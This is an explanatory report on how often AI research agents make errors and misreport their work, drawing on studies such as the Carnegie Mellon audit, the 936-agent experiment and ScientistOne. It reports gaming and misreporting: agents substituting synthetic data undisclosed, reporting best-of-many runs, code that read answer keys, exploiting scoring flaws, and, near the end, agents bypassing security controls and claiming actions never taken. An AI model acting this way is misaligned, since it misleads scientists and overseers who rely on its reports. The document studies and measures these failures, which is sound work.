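Nusrat and Nusrat ran five tests, and the simplest correction for multiple testing multiplies each p-value by five. CDO1 would still be significant, at about 0.02, while the p-value for the signature's ranking result would rise to 0.08.

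They summarise the outcome as one supported discovery, one uncertain result and one false one, counting the two breast cancer genes as a single hypothesis. If the genes are counted separately, one claim in four held up, with a Wilson interval of about 5% to 70%. That range includes the 57.9% that Edison measured for synthesis statements, but also much lower rates. The audit is more useful for its method than for this estimate, since any user with the data and some programming skill can copy it.

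The paper lists several of its own limits. Using random gene sets treats genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway are not. All the tests reused the datasets Kosmos had analysed, and computation can confirm an association without showing its cause.

### A small mistake that travelled

Both evaluations looked at finished claims. In drug research, an agent's answer is often the input to its next step, and a wrong answer can do damage before anyone reads a report. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, BioPharma Dive, 30 September 2026) describes an AI chemistry agent that was trying to find out whether a particular molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and kept going. Mukherjee is concerned about what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

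One anecdote can't show how often agents are wrong, but other research shows how easily this can happen. *Mozi* (2026) gives the example of an agent that picks a variant of a protein that plays no role in the disease. The hours then spent computing which molecules bind to that variant are wasted, even if every later step is correct. Copying errors can have the same effect, because chemistry software represents a molecule as a string of characters, and a changed string may describe a different molecule. *DrugCoding* (2026) counted how often agents passed the wrong molecule to a tool on two drug-discovery benchmarks. A new agent built to avoid such mistakes still made 111, and three older designs made between 398 and 494.

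Errors can also start in the tool. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) tested Biomni with software that predicts which of 2,009 compounds block a potassium channel in the heart, a common safety problem. Biomni had to pick 402 compounds for measurement and decide which of the full set should go to laboratory testing. One type of disturbance in the software changed both its list and its testing decisions in six of eight cases. The list still contained 351 known blockers, because every swap replaced one blocker with another. An accuracy score for the whole list would not have shown the change, although the laboratory would have received different compounds.

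Errors like these can go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of general-purpose agents back to the original mistake. The typical error passed through five recorded steps before it surfaced. In one part of the data, misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with five for invented facts, though the 8.5 figure is based on only ten cases. The agent delivered a wrong output in 72 of the 95 runs and gave no answer in the other 23, which is easier to notice. In 90% of one system's failed runs, the run already contained evidence against the mistake that the agent had not used. Agents built for science seem to have a similar weakness. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) found that they rarely corrected themselves after a disturbed input had misled them.

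### Measurements from 2026

The newer studies mostly measure how well agents read. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined three deep-research systems, which search for documents and write a cited report, and traced unfaithful or wrongly cited claims to the components that introduced them. Components that summarised one document at a time had mistake rates of 0.9% to 14.9%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 62.0% for a component that summarised all the documents from a search together and 70.8% for the researcher agent.

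These rates are not comparable with Edison's 82.1% for literature statements. Here, a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a mistake, whereas Edison's experts checked only whether the literature supported the claim. Still, as with Kosmos, reporting one source goes fairly well and combining several goes badly.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked AI systems whether someone had already done a research project, as scientists do before starting one. The questions came from accepted papers. When GPT-6 Astra searched the literature itself, it described the question as open in only 8% of its answers. When it was given the same papers it had found, the share rose to 30%, so the papers alone do not explain the low share. Across six systems, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims (68%, reported interval 38% to 100%) that one of the supplied papers was a near match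 for the new idea. Treating the 38 claims as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 81%. The reported interval is probably wider because of the clustering problem again.

When an agent wrongly labels a new idea as old, the mistake is especially hard to discover later. An experiment may expose a false discovery claim by Kosmos, but a doctoral student who drops an idea because of such a label will never run the experiment.

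In *DiscoveryAgent*, outside researchers Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) also ran Kosmos, giving it about 40,000 labelled recordings of how stars change in brightness and asking for a program that sorts the stars into seven types. Kosmos's program reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the seven types) of 85.12%, slightly above the 83.56% of a model built on expert-designed features. This shows that Kosmos can do competent work when there is an answer key. But the figure measures how accurately a program labels stars, so it is not comparable to Edison's 85.5% for data-analysis statements and does not measure how many claims in a Kosmos report are true.

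### What a field error rate would need

A field error rate is the share of an agent's claims or tasks that turn out wrong in users' own work. As of the end of November 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Edison do not appear to have published one for their research agents. Edison's study comes closest, but its runs were not a sample of customer use.

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports an error rate from real use for AI agents that hold phone calls with patients and fill in forms from what they hear. The developer had people re-check every form field from a random 2.5% of all real calls. In two periods in late 2025, the reviewers corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of the fields. A form is much easier to check than a hypothesis about ageing neurons, but the same procedure would work for research agents.

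The phone figures also show why an error rate needs a clear denominator. The share of calls with at least one corrected field fell from 0.58% in the first period to 0.44% in the second, even though the error rate per field rose. For Kosmos, about a fifth of the claims were wrong, but almost every discovery of 25 claims would contain at least one wrong claim. Users need both numbers. Error rates should also account for claims that nobody can verify. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, counts these separately from false claims and reports the error rate with and without them.

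Developers who count only the errors in their logs can miss some of an agent's mistakes. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), on drug discovery, defines an operational error as a visible tool failure, such as a timeout or a malformed input. Software can count these automatically, but an agent that looks up the wrong molecule gets a normal answer and leaves no error in the log.

A developer should fix the **sampling rule** in advance and draw at random from all users' runs. A developer that relied on complaints would count only the errors users noticed. Taking fewer claims from each report, and sampling more reports, reduces the total number of claims needed. To measure an error rate of about 20% to within five points either way, a developer would need about 246 independent claims. With a ρ of 0.05 and ten claims per report, it would need about 360 claims from 36 reports. With 34 claims per report,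 as in Edison's study, it would need about 650.

**Judges** should work independently of the developer and should not know whether a claim came from an agent or a person. Edison's experts knew, because their instructions began by saying that the company was building an AI scientist. But blinding does not make judges consistent. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which traces numbers in agent-written papers to their sources, an annotator relabelled 20 claims without seeing the original labels and matched them in only 75% of cases. Every changed label was harsher. A difference of a few points between two agents could come entirely from the judges, so each claim needs at least two judges, and the developer should publish how often they agree.

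Finally, reviewers need a **severity scale** because "wrong" covers errors of very different seriousness. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's notes. Between 28% and 97% of the same notes contained an error, depending on how strict the review was. One vendor published a figure of 90.2% for captured information but counted only major or critical omissions as defects, which a reader could not tell from the number. Edison's verdicts had no severity scale. One expert rejected a literature statement largely because carnosine does not have "specialized roles" at the cell membrane, and this counted as much as mixing up the mice. A scale for research agents could separate errors of wording, errors that change a conclusion, and errors that would send a laboratory after the wrong target.

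None of this is very expensive for a company. Edison estimates that an expert needs two hours for a data analysis, so checking 360 claims once would take about 720 hours, or four months of one person's time. A second judge would double that. Getting access to the reports could be harder. Users' reports contain unpublished results, and a drug company will not want strangers reading them. The developer would have to ask for consent, and the users who agree may differ from those who refuse.

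## Do agents misreport their own research?

Edison's experts judged whether the claims in a report were true, which is a separate question from whether the report faithfully describes what the agent did. When Kosmos mixed up the values for some of the mice, its report still matched what its notebook had computed, so the mistake was an honest error. If the report had mentioned only the most impressive of ten analyses in the notebook, that would have been misreporting, even if every number in the report was correct.

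Misreporting in this sense does not require an intention to deceive, which would be hard to establish for a language model. Finding it requires comparing the report with the record of the run, whereas finding an honest error usually requires someone who knows the subject.

### How each kind inflates a result

The crudest kind of misreporting is the **invented result**, a number that no experiment produced or that came from made-up data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of research integrity, describes a common case in which an experiment fails to run, the agent generates placeholder data, and it then writes up the analysis as if the experiment had succeeded. The agent can inflate a result by any amount this way, because it can generate data that fit its hypothesis perfectly.

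**Reporting the best of many runs** inflates a result through luck. Suppose our biologist wants a program that tells young neurons from old ones, and the agent trains ten versions, all of which are right 80% of the time. On a test set of 1,000 cells, chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will score about 82%. If the agent reports only that version, it shows a two-point improvement that does not exist. Versions tested on the same cells tend to make some of the same mistakes, which shrinks the gain. Running many significance tests also produces false results by chance. Ten tests of effects that are not real have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold.

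**Tuning on test data** repeats this on a larger scale. Machine learning researchers normally fit a program on training data, use validation data to choose between versions, and use the test data once at the end. In the biologist's example, an agent that tried a hundred versions and kept the one that scored best on the test data would reach about 83%. If test cases end up in the training data, the program can memorise the answers and score 100%.

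**Choosing easy benchmarks** can mislead readers even when every reported number is correct. A method that scores 95% on easy datasets and 60% on hard ones looks excellent if the paper covers only the easy ones. Human researchers do all of these things too, but an agent can run a hundred versions overnight and write the paper before anyone has looked at them.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for these practices in two open-source systems that take a machine learning task and return a paper. One was The AI Scientist v2, the successor to Sakana AI's first version. The other was Agent Laboratory, which the chip company AMD developed with Johns Hopkins University, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*.

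The Carnegie Mellon team invented a task so that neither system could recall published results. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (for example, exactly three triangles, with a red symbol in fourth place) determines whether the row is accepted or rejected. The systems had to develop a program that predicts which rows are accepted.

| Test | Runs per system | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
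|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 4 of 20 benchmarks | 1,000 with the best known scores shown, 1,000 without | Took the first four on the list in 82.4% of its selections (79.6% without scores) | 47.1% of choices from the easiest of five tiers (18.0% without scores) |
| Use test data with a known ceiling | 20 | No peeking, but substituted data in 2 runs | No peeking, but substituted data in 5 runs |
| Report two equally valid metrics | 40 | Followed the order in the prompt | Reported neither metric in 16 runs |
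| Pick the result to report | 200 with normal test scores, 200 with reversed ones | Picked the weakest candidate in 1%, then 10% | Picked the weakest candidate in 0%, then 49% |

In the first test, the team used random codes to hide the difficulty of the 20 datasets and shuffled their order, so the only clue was the best known score for each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 named specific benchmarks in only about a third of its runs, but when it did, it chose easy ones much more often if it had seen the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the datasets listed first, which is careless but does not make its results look better.

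For the second test, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Even a program that knew the rule exactly could then match only about 80% or 70% of the test labels, so a clearly higher score would suggest that it had seen them. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs and 97.48% in a fourth. The team found from the code that these scores were so high because the system had used only part of the dataset or generated its own. It did this in five of 20 runs (25%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 47%), and its papers sometimes left this out. Agent Laboratory did it in two of 20 (10%, interval 3% to 30%), and neither paper disclosed it. In one of these two runs, it used synthetic data, according to the logs to speed up training, and reported 66%. That score was below the 70% ceiling, so it could not have revealed the substitution.

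The team found no sign that either system chose metrics to make its results look good. In all 20 runs that listed the metrics in one particular order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first, including the ten runs in which that metric gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced the requested metrics with others, such as training loss.

The last test examined the step in both systems that compares candidate results and picks one to develop or report. The team gave this step five candidates, ranked by their training and validation scores, and then reversed the test scores so that the top-ranked candidate had the worst test score. A step that ignored test data would have made the same choice as before. The AI Scientist v2 picked the lowest-ranked candidate in almost half the trials, which means that its design encourages reporting the best of many results. However, the reversed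 candidates were artificial, and a careful researcher might also distrust a program that does well in validation and fails the test. The trials measure how strongly test scores sway the choice, not how often real papers from these systems contain inflated numbers.

To test whether an outsider could detect such flaws, the team had a language model audit 200 projects for each of the four problems. Half of the projects had the flaw, which the team had planted in some cases. Given only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. In a batch of 100 papers, 20 of them flawed, it would flag about 16 of the flawed papers and 24 clean ones.

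Later accounts of the study have been less precise than the preprint. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the team had observed peeking at test data during training, whereas the preprint reports that neither system did this and that the problem was in the selection step. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, Shah said that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The preprint supports a narrower claim, that both systems sometimes substituted synthetic data without disclosing it.

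### What newer agents do

The Carnegie Mellon study covers two systems, running on models now well out of date, and one artificial task. Studies from 2026 suggest that outright invention has become a smaller part of the problem. *Beyond fabrication* re-examined a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity, which many commentators took as evidence of fabrication. Annotators then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Some of these may be clerical slips, but they still mislead readers. The pass rate also depends on the judge, since a second AI judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

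Some agents still report the best of many runs. *Beyond fabrication* summarises a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice. When the study's author removed the selection that went beyond what the rules allowed, little of the claimed improvement remained.

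Rerunning an agent's code also misses some misreporting. *Beyond the Text* (2026) found 33 agent-written projects whose code reproduced the reported scores, but in eight of them the code did not do what the paper claimed. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reproduced the numbers in all five first drafts. Yet one abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. Another claimed a gain from language-model embeddings, although scrambled embeddings had changed the result just as much. The agent had written a rule for this situation before seeing the data but did not apply it. After review, the agents added the missing conditions and withdrew the claim about the embeddings.

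The strongest agents in these studies may misreport less. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented data in the two rejected papers. But David Africa wrote that the personas paper's results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", as quoted in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

### Are the warnings enough?

Developers of both systems in the Carnegie Mellon study have responded to it. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were "worth taking seriously", but that current systems come with many disclaimers saying that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's developers, said that his team does not advocate publishing the outputs as they are.

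*Agent Laboratory* (2025), which introduced the system of that name, warns that the system could make it easier to produce "substandard or misleading scientific outputs" and asks users to disclose the AI's involvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that The AI Scientist's developers recommend treating its results as hints for follow-up studies, and that Agent Laboratory's designers intended it as a co-pilot for human researchers.

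But a warning only helps users who can act on it. Users who take the disclaimer seriously will probably read the draft carefully, but the Carnegie Mellon auditor did no better than chance with only the draft. Users would have to check the code and logs, which costs far more than generating the paper. According to the survey, an Agent Laboratory paper costs about $2.33 with one older model, while Edison allows an expert two hours to check a single data analysis.

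Users under pressure to publish also have little reason to check for misreporting. It makes results look better, so they will be happiest with the drafts that most need checking. Such a user could even order ten papers for $23.30 and submit the most impressive. Conscientious users can also miss these flaws, which Shah told *Science* can enter a study without its authors' knowledge. Neither side offered data on how many users check, so most laboratories may do so.

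Disclaimers also don't fix faults that developers could fix themselves. Developers decide whether the selection step sees the test scores, and hiding the scores would remove one source of inflated results, however careful the user is. A developer that celebrates a generated paper for passing peer review, as Sakana AI did with The AI Scientist v2, also promotes the use that its warnings discourage.

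Miyai et al. (2026) are more forthcoming about their own system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. Their agent works like a novice student who receives a paper from a human mentor, looks for its limitations, proposes and tests an improvement, and writes up the result. DeepReviewer, an automatic reviewer, scored the agent's papers above those of existing fully automated systems. But the team's own evaluation and the reviews at Agents4Science, a venue for AI-driven research, revealed important limitations, and the team warns against applying current systems of this kind directly. It also reports the risks it met during development and has released the generated papers with its own annotations. Developers have an incentive to overrate their systems, so this warning carries some weight. The case also shows that papers can score well with an automatic reviewer and still have problems that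 people find when they read them closely.

### Agents checking agents

Schmidgall has since helped lead the largest test so far of whether agents can report their work more faithfully. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the preprint, by Rehaan Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues at the research platform alphaXiv and many universities. Over twelve weeks from August to November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, which produced 936 studies with code and data. Most trained or examined small open language models. Human operators chose topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

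The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, which makes it much harder for invented numbers to get into a paper. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. But a ledger is reliable only if its links are correct. *Beyond fabrication* found that checking only whether a number appears somewhere in an agent's files misses 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers. Even a correct link can lead to the output of a flawed experiment.

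In the first laboratory to join, 20 of 62 agents also publicly corrected their own work before publication, making 32 corrections in all. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* quotes one post that began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and the figure would have been much higher if agents had routinely hidden their failures. The number of corrections is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many claims needed correcting.

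In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65. Referees who read only the text could barely tell flawed drafts from corrected ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these disclosed the limitation.

Reading the code worked better. While the referees were offline, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found that each differed seriously from what its paper claimed. In the first, the program looked up the answers in the answer key. In the second, the prompt already contained the functions that the model was meant to find, and in the third, a script replaced wrong attempts with the right answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, the agent behind a different paper discovered that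 benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment, and retracted the submission. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. A ledger could not have exposed the leak, because the experiment really had produced the 91.7%.

A guest editor settled disputes that reading could not by turning 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and running them on the original data. About half of the criticisms the referees had called major (77 of 156) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did a fifth of those they had called minor (24 of 120).

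Interpretation was again the weakest point. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one. The agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Some agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (caused by sending a service too many requests) as a "collapse" of self-improvement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a similar result from 72 student projects, where agent reviewers reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context.

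This makes one of the preprint's more flattering results hard to believe. Two Gemini models compared 202 agent papers with matched human preprints without knowing who had written them, and rated the agent papers about two points higher out of ten on how well their claims fitted their evidence. But these judges read only the text, and the study gave 21 text-only judge set-ups a simple check with scrambled words, which all of them failed. The agents' overall advantage in this comparison also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

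The study has other weaknesses. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) points out that it has not been peer reviewed and that the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened. Many of the agents also ran on the same few model families and shared blind spots.

Despite these reservations, the study is good evidence that laboratories can reduce the kinds of misreporting that leave traces in code and files. The most useful measures were ordinary ones, such as credit for negative results, saved outputs, and a reviewer that runs the code. Some of these require few resources. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a project on self-improving agents, agents exploited flaws in their scoring four times. In two of these cases, they had described the exploit in their notes or final messages before the operator noticed it in the scores.

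These measures are harder to apply to a product for outside scientists. The 35 laboratories could decide what their agents earned credit for, but people who pay for a research agent want discoveries. A developer whose agent reported support for 22.6% of its hypotheses might lose customers to one whose agent reported a higher figure. The experiments were also entirely computational, so a reviewer could repeat them from start to finish. For the biologist's study, a reviewer agent could rerun every analysis of her table, but checking the measurements in it would take another set of mice.

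## Can users catch the mistakes?

The agents in the 936-agent experiment could rerun each other's analyses before publishing. An outside user normally works with a single agent, so she has to rely on her own checks and any aids the developer builds into the product. Claude Science records the provenance of every figure, and its reviewer agent compares the main agent's claims with that record.

### How the two aids work

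Suppose our biologist asks Claude Science to plot flippase expression against age. The agent writes and runs code, and a notebook stores the code, its output and the software environment. When the agent saves the plot, the app attaches a provenance panel. According to Anthropic's product glossary, the panel contains this notebook record, the conversation and any problems the reviewer found. If she later asks for a different axis, the app saves a new version and keeps the old one. Each figure also comes with a plain-language description of how the agent made it.

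She can use this record to settle specific doubts. If the plot shows 22 mice and she measured 23, she can look for the line of code that dropped one. The expert who caught Kosmos's mix-up of the mice had no code to look at and had to repeat the analysis. Looking for the faulty line should be quicker if she can read Python or R. A user who can't read code has only the description, which presumably comes from the same model and may repeat its mistake.

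The reviewer agent does some of this reading for her. After a reply, and periodically during long work, it re-reads the main agent's recent replies, the plan she approved, the saved files and the execution record. Anthropic's examples of what it looks for include a result reported as computed when nothing ran, a number that doesn't match the file it came from, a citation that doesn't support its claim, and a skipped step in the plan. Each finding appears on a card with the claim, the evidence and a link to the relevant point in the conversation. The main agent then either corrects the work or explains why the finding doesn't apply. A user who skims could easily mistake a confident explanation for a correction, so it is worth opening the card.

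The reviewer does not rerun analyses or judge whether a method suits the research question, so a mix-up like the one with the mice could pass review. Users can add their own criteria to every review, such as a requirement that the number of animals match the lab's records, but only for problems they anticipate.

Automatic review is on by default for Anthropic's Max, Team and Enterprise plans but off for Pro, and reviews count against the plan's usage. A doctoral student on Pro gets no automatic check unless she turns it on. Biomni's reviewer runs only when the user asks for it. According to Biomni's *Scientific Review*, the reviewer checks for a wider range of problems, including scientific errors, incorrect use of data and missing limitations, though it won't necessarily find them.

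### What a clean review is worth

Suppose an agent's report contains 100 statements, 20 of them wrong, which is close to the overall error rate Edison measured for Kosmos. If a reviewer agent flags 60% of the wrong statements and 10% of the right ones, it will flag 12 wrong statements and 8 right ones. The 80 statements it doesn't flag will still contain 8 errors.

This reviewer is useful. The biologist finds 12 errors by checking the 20 statements it flagged, and she would expect to find only 4 by checking 20 at random. But a tenth of the unflagged statements are wrong. If errors are independent, a page with 20 unflagged statements has only about a 12% chance of having no errors.

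The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every kind of error equally well, which may not be true. Quartz (2026) reports that Claude Science runs on existing Claude models, so the agent and its reviewer probably share habits and gaps in knowledge. If the model tends to misuse a statistical test, it may do so as the agent and then approve the result as the reviewer. The table shows what happens if the reviewer catches none of the errors that come from a shared blind spot and 60% of the rest.

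| Errors from shared blind spots | Wrong statements flagged | Right statements flagged | Errors among unflagged statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| 10 of the 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 of 86 (16%) |
| All 20 | 0 | 8 | 20 of 92 (22%) |

In the last row, every flag is a false alarm, and the unflagged statements contain a slightly higher share of errors than the unreviewed report. Asking the same reviewer to look again would not help much. In the middle row, it would miss ten errors however many times she asked. A colleague, or a reviewer built on another company's model, might catch some of them.

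The share of flags worth following up also depends on how good the original work is. If only 2 of the 100 statements were wrong, the same reviewer would flag about one of them along with ten correct statements. As research agents improve, a reviewer with a fixed false-positive rate will waste more of the user's time for each error it finds.

### Measured catch rates and false alarms

Anthropic's description of its reviewer includes neither a catch rate nor a false-positive rate, but *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI systems find errors in finished policy evaluation papers in economics. In early 2025, the best models caught around 30% of errors. By February 2026 they caught about five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%.

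That last figure is for papers with one error each. The catch rate fell when a paper contained several, as a typical Kosmos run probably does. The two economists measured false alarms with an older model, so the 99% has no matching false-positive rate. They also found the confidence scores too poorly calibrated for deciding when a human can skip the check, which is what a busy user would want them for.

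According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave 15 language models the clinical trial papers from a 2008 experiment, in which researchers had planted errors. The 607 human reviewers in 2008 had found 27% of the errors, while the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. However, nobody had told the human reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they had grounds to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, one of the researchers behind the Carnegie Mellon study, called the comparison a little unfair for this reason. Users may well stop early too when checking a report they want to believe, so the 27% figure is still a useful warning.

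False alarms are harder to count because someone has to examine each one. In November 2026, a post on X claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that the project behind the claim had screened about 50,000 papers only for things like plagiarism and chatbot text, and that the 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to examine a few of the reported errors.

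The first item on the list concerned a paper's claim that its galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was generous but had evidence behind it, so he did not count it as an error. The AI's proposed correction relied on a single calibration method that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had reason to be harsh, since he had co-written a critique of the paper's claim. He looked at too few items to estimate a false-positive rate, but Durrett was right to complain that a project meant to save human effort ended up with experts correcting the AI.

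Authors who use AI to check their own drafts have had better experiences. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* cites a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, in which 35% said that Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts. These researchers knew their own experiments, so they could probably dismiss a false alarm in seconds, while someone reading an agent's report has to look up whether its claims are correct.

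### Tying claims to evidence during the writing

A reviewer looks for broken links between claims and evidence after the agent has made its claims. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google Cloud, describes a research agent designed to build in those links from the start. Google later renamed the agent the Science One Framework. Every claim the agent makes must lead to a source of the right type: a citation to a real paper that matches the agent's description of it, a number to a recorded output, a description of a method to the code, and a conclusion to the claims that support it.

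The agent works in three stages. It first follows references through Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and reads up to 100 papers in full. Every reference in the final paper comes from this search, so the model never has to recall one from memory. Next, it tries solutions in parallel and stores their scores and logs. Finally, it drafts an outline that links each factual claim to its evidence, such as a line in a log. An ordinary program checks that the linked evidence exists and that the reported score matches the stored one. A language model then looks for exaggeration, contradictions and unfair comparisons, and the agent revises the outline until the checks find no more problems or further rounds bring no improvement. Because paraphrasing can distort a correct claim, a "Claim Verifier" checks the finished text against the evidence.

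To measure the effect, the team ran this agent and four open-source ones three times on each of five problems in computer systems, such as moving data between clouds cheaply. All five agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team then audited the 75 papers by rerunning the code, looking up the references, and using language models to compare the code with the task rules and with the paper's description of the method.

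| Agent | Reported score matched a rerun | Code broke the task rules | Invented references | Method description matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

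The score check covers only 12 papers per agent because the scores on one of the five problems depend on the hardware. Readers could not have found most of these faults from the papers alone. In one paper, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39, but the program it submitted scored 22.79. The higher number came from a different experiment in the same run.

The results suggest that building in the links works, but they compare whole systems, so they can't show how much each part contributes. The AI Scientist v2 also had no invented references, because it takes them from search results too. This suggests that ScientistOne's clean bibliography comes from the database search rather than the tags or the verifier. The samples are small, so even twelve successes out of twelve give a Wilson interval of 76% to 100%. The AI Scientist v2 was built for training machine learning models and fitted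 these problems badly, so Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on task rules and method descriptions. Google designed both the winning agent and the audit.

ScientistOne wrote one bad method description, which the Claim Verifier missed. The agent's paper presented a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed set of routing rules that never called a language model. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's announcement of the system, uses the phrase "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of what competing systems wrote, but the results section of the paper on ScientistOne attributes it to Google's own agent.

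The tags worked well for numbers. Of 639 numerical claims in ScientistOne's papers, 627 were within 5% of the value in the log line they pointed to, and most of the other 12 were mistakes by the matching program. As with the 936 agents' ledger, this does not show that the experiments were sound. The verifier was also weak on claims without numbers, and some papers called their solutions "near-optimal" without enough support. An automatic reviewer recommended accepting 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers, three times as many as for the next best agent. Meng and Pfister call the system an experimental prototype that is not ready for production, so outside scientists can't rely on it yet.

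### What early users of Claude Science found

A few interviews with scientists give some evidence of how such aids work in practice. Mackenzie interviewed three for *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*. Anthropic had given two of them, Stephen Francis of the University of California, San Francisco, and Jérôme Lecoq, early access, and both appear in its launch announcement. These two are experts in their fields whom the company chose, so they probably had a better experience than an average user would and were better at finding mistakes.

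Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours, used the tool to write code and to search obscure databases for evidence that supported his findings. It also suggested next steps, which often included his own top three ideas and a couple he had not considered. Some of the suggestions led nowhere, which he regards as normal in research. In Anthropic's announcement, he says analyses took about a tenth of the time they had taken before, and his group independently validated the results.

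Lecoq valued the provenance, which let him see how the tool had derived each fact in a literature review. But the tool made occasional mistakes, so his team had to check the reviews carefully. It could not access papers behind paywalls, and he found it weak at judging a paper's quality, as opposed to counting how many papers support an idea. Provenance doesn't help much with this last problem, because a review can cite ten poor studies accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion. According to Anthropic, his team is now working with specialists to improve the agents that criticise the drafts.

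Early in testing, the researchers with early access asked for a "replication" button that would make the AI go over its own output sceptically. They already had the code and the history of every result, but still wanted something to do the checking for them. Francis said that the button led to noticeable improvements in accuracy, but this remark is the only evidence of the improvement, and Mackenzie's article gives no error counts from before or after. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, liked that Claude Science shows its code and its reasons at each step. All three scientists plan to keep using it.

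### Failures that users don't see

The early users could only describe the errors they noticed. Two 2026 studies of AI agents, neither about research agents, suggest that many other errors go unnoticed.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 types of failure. They asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios for five types each and score, from 1 to 5, how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. The failures rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls and reporting actions the agent had never taken.

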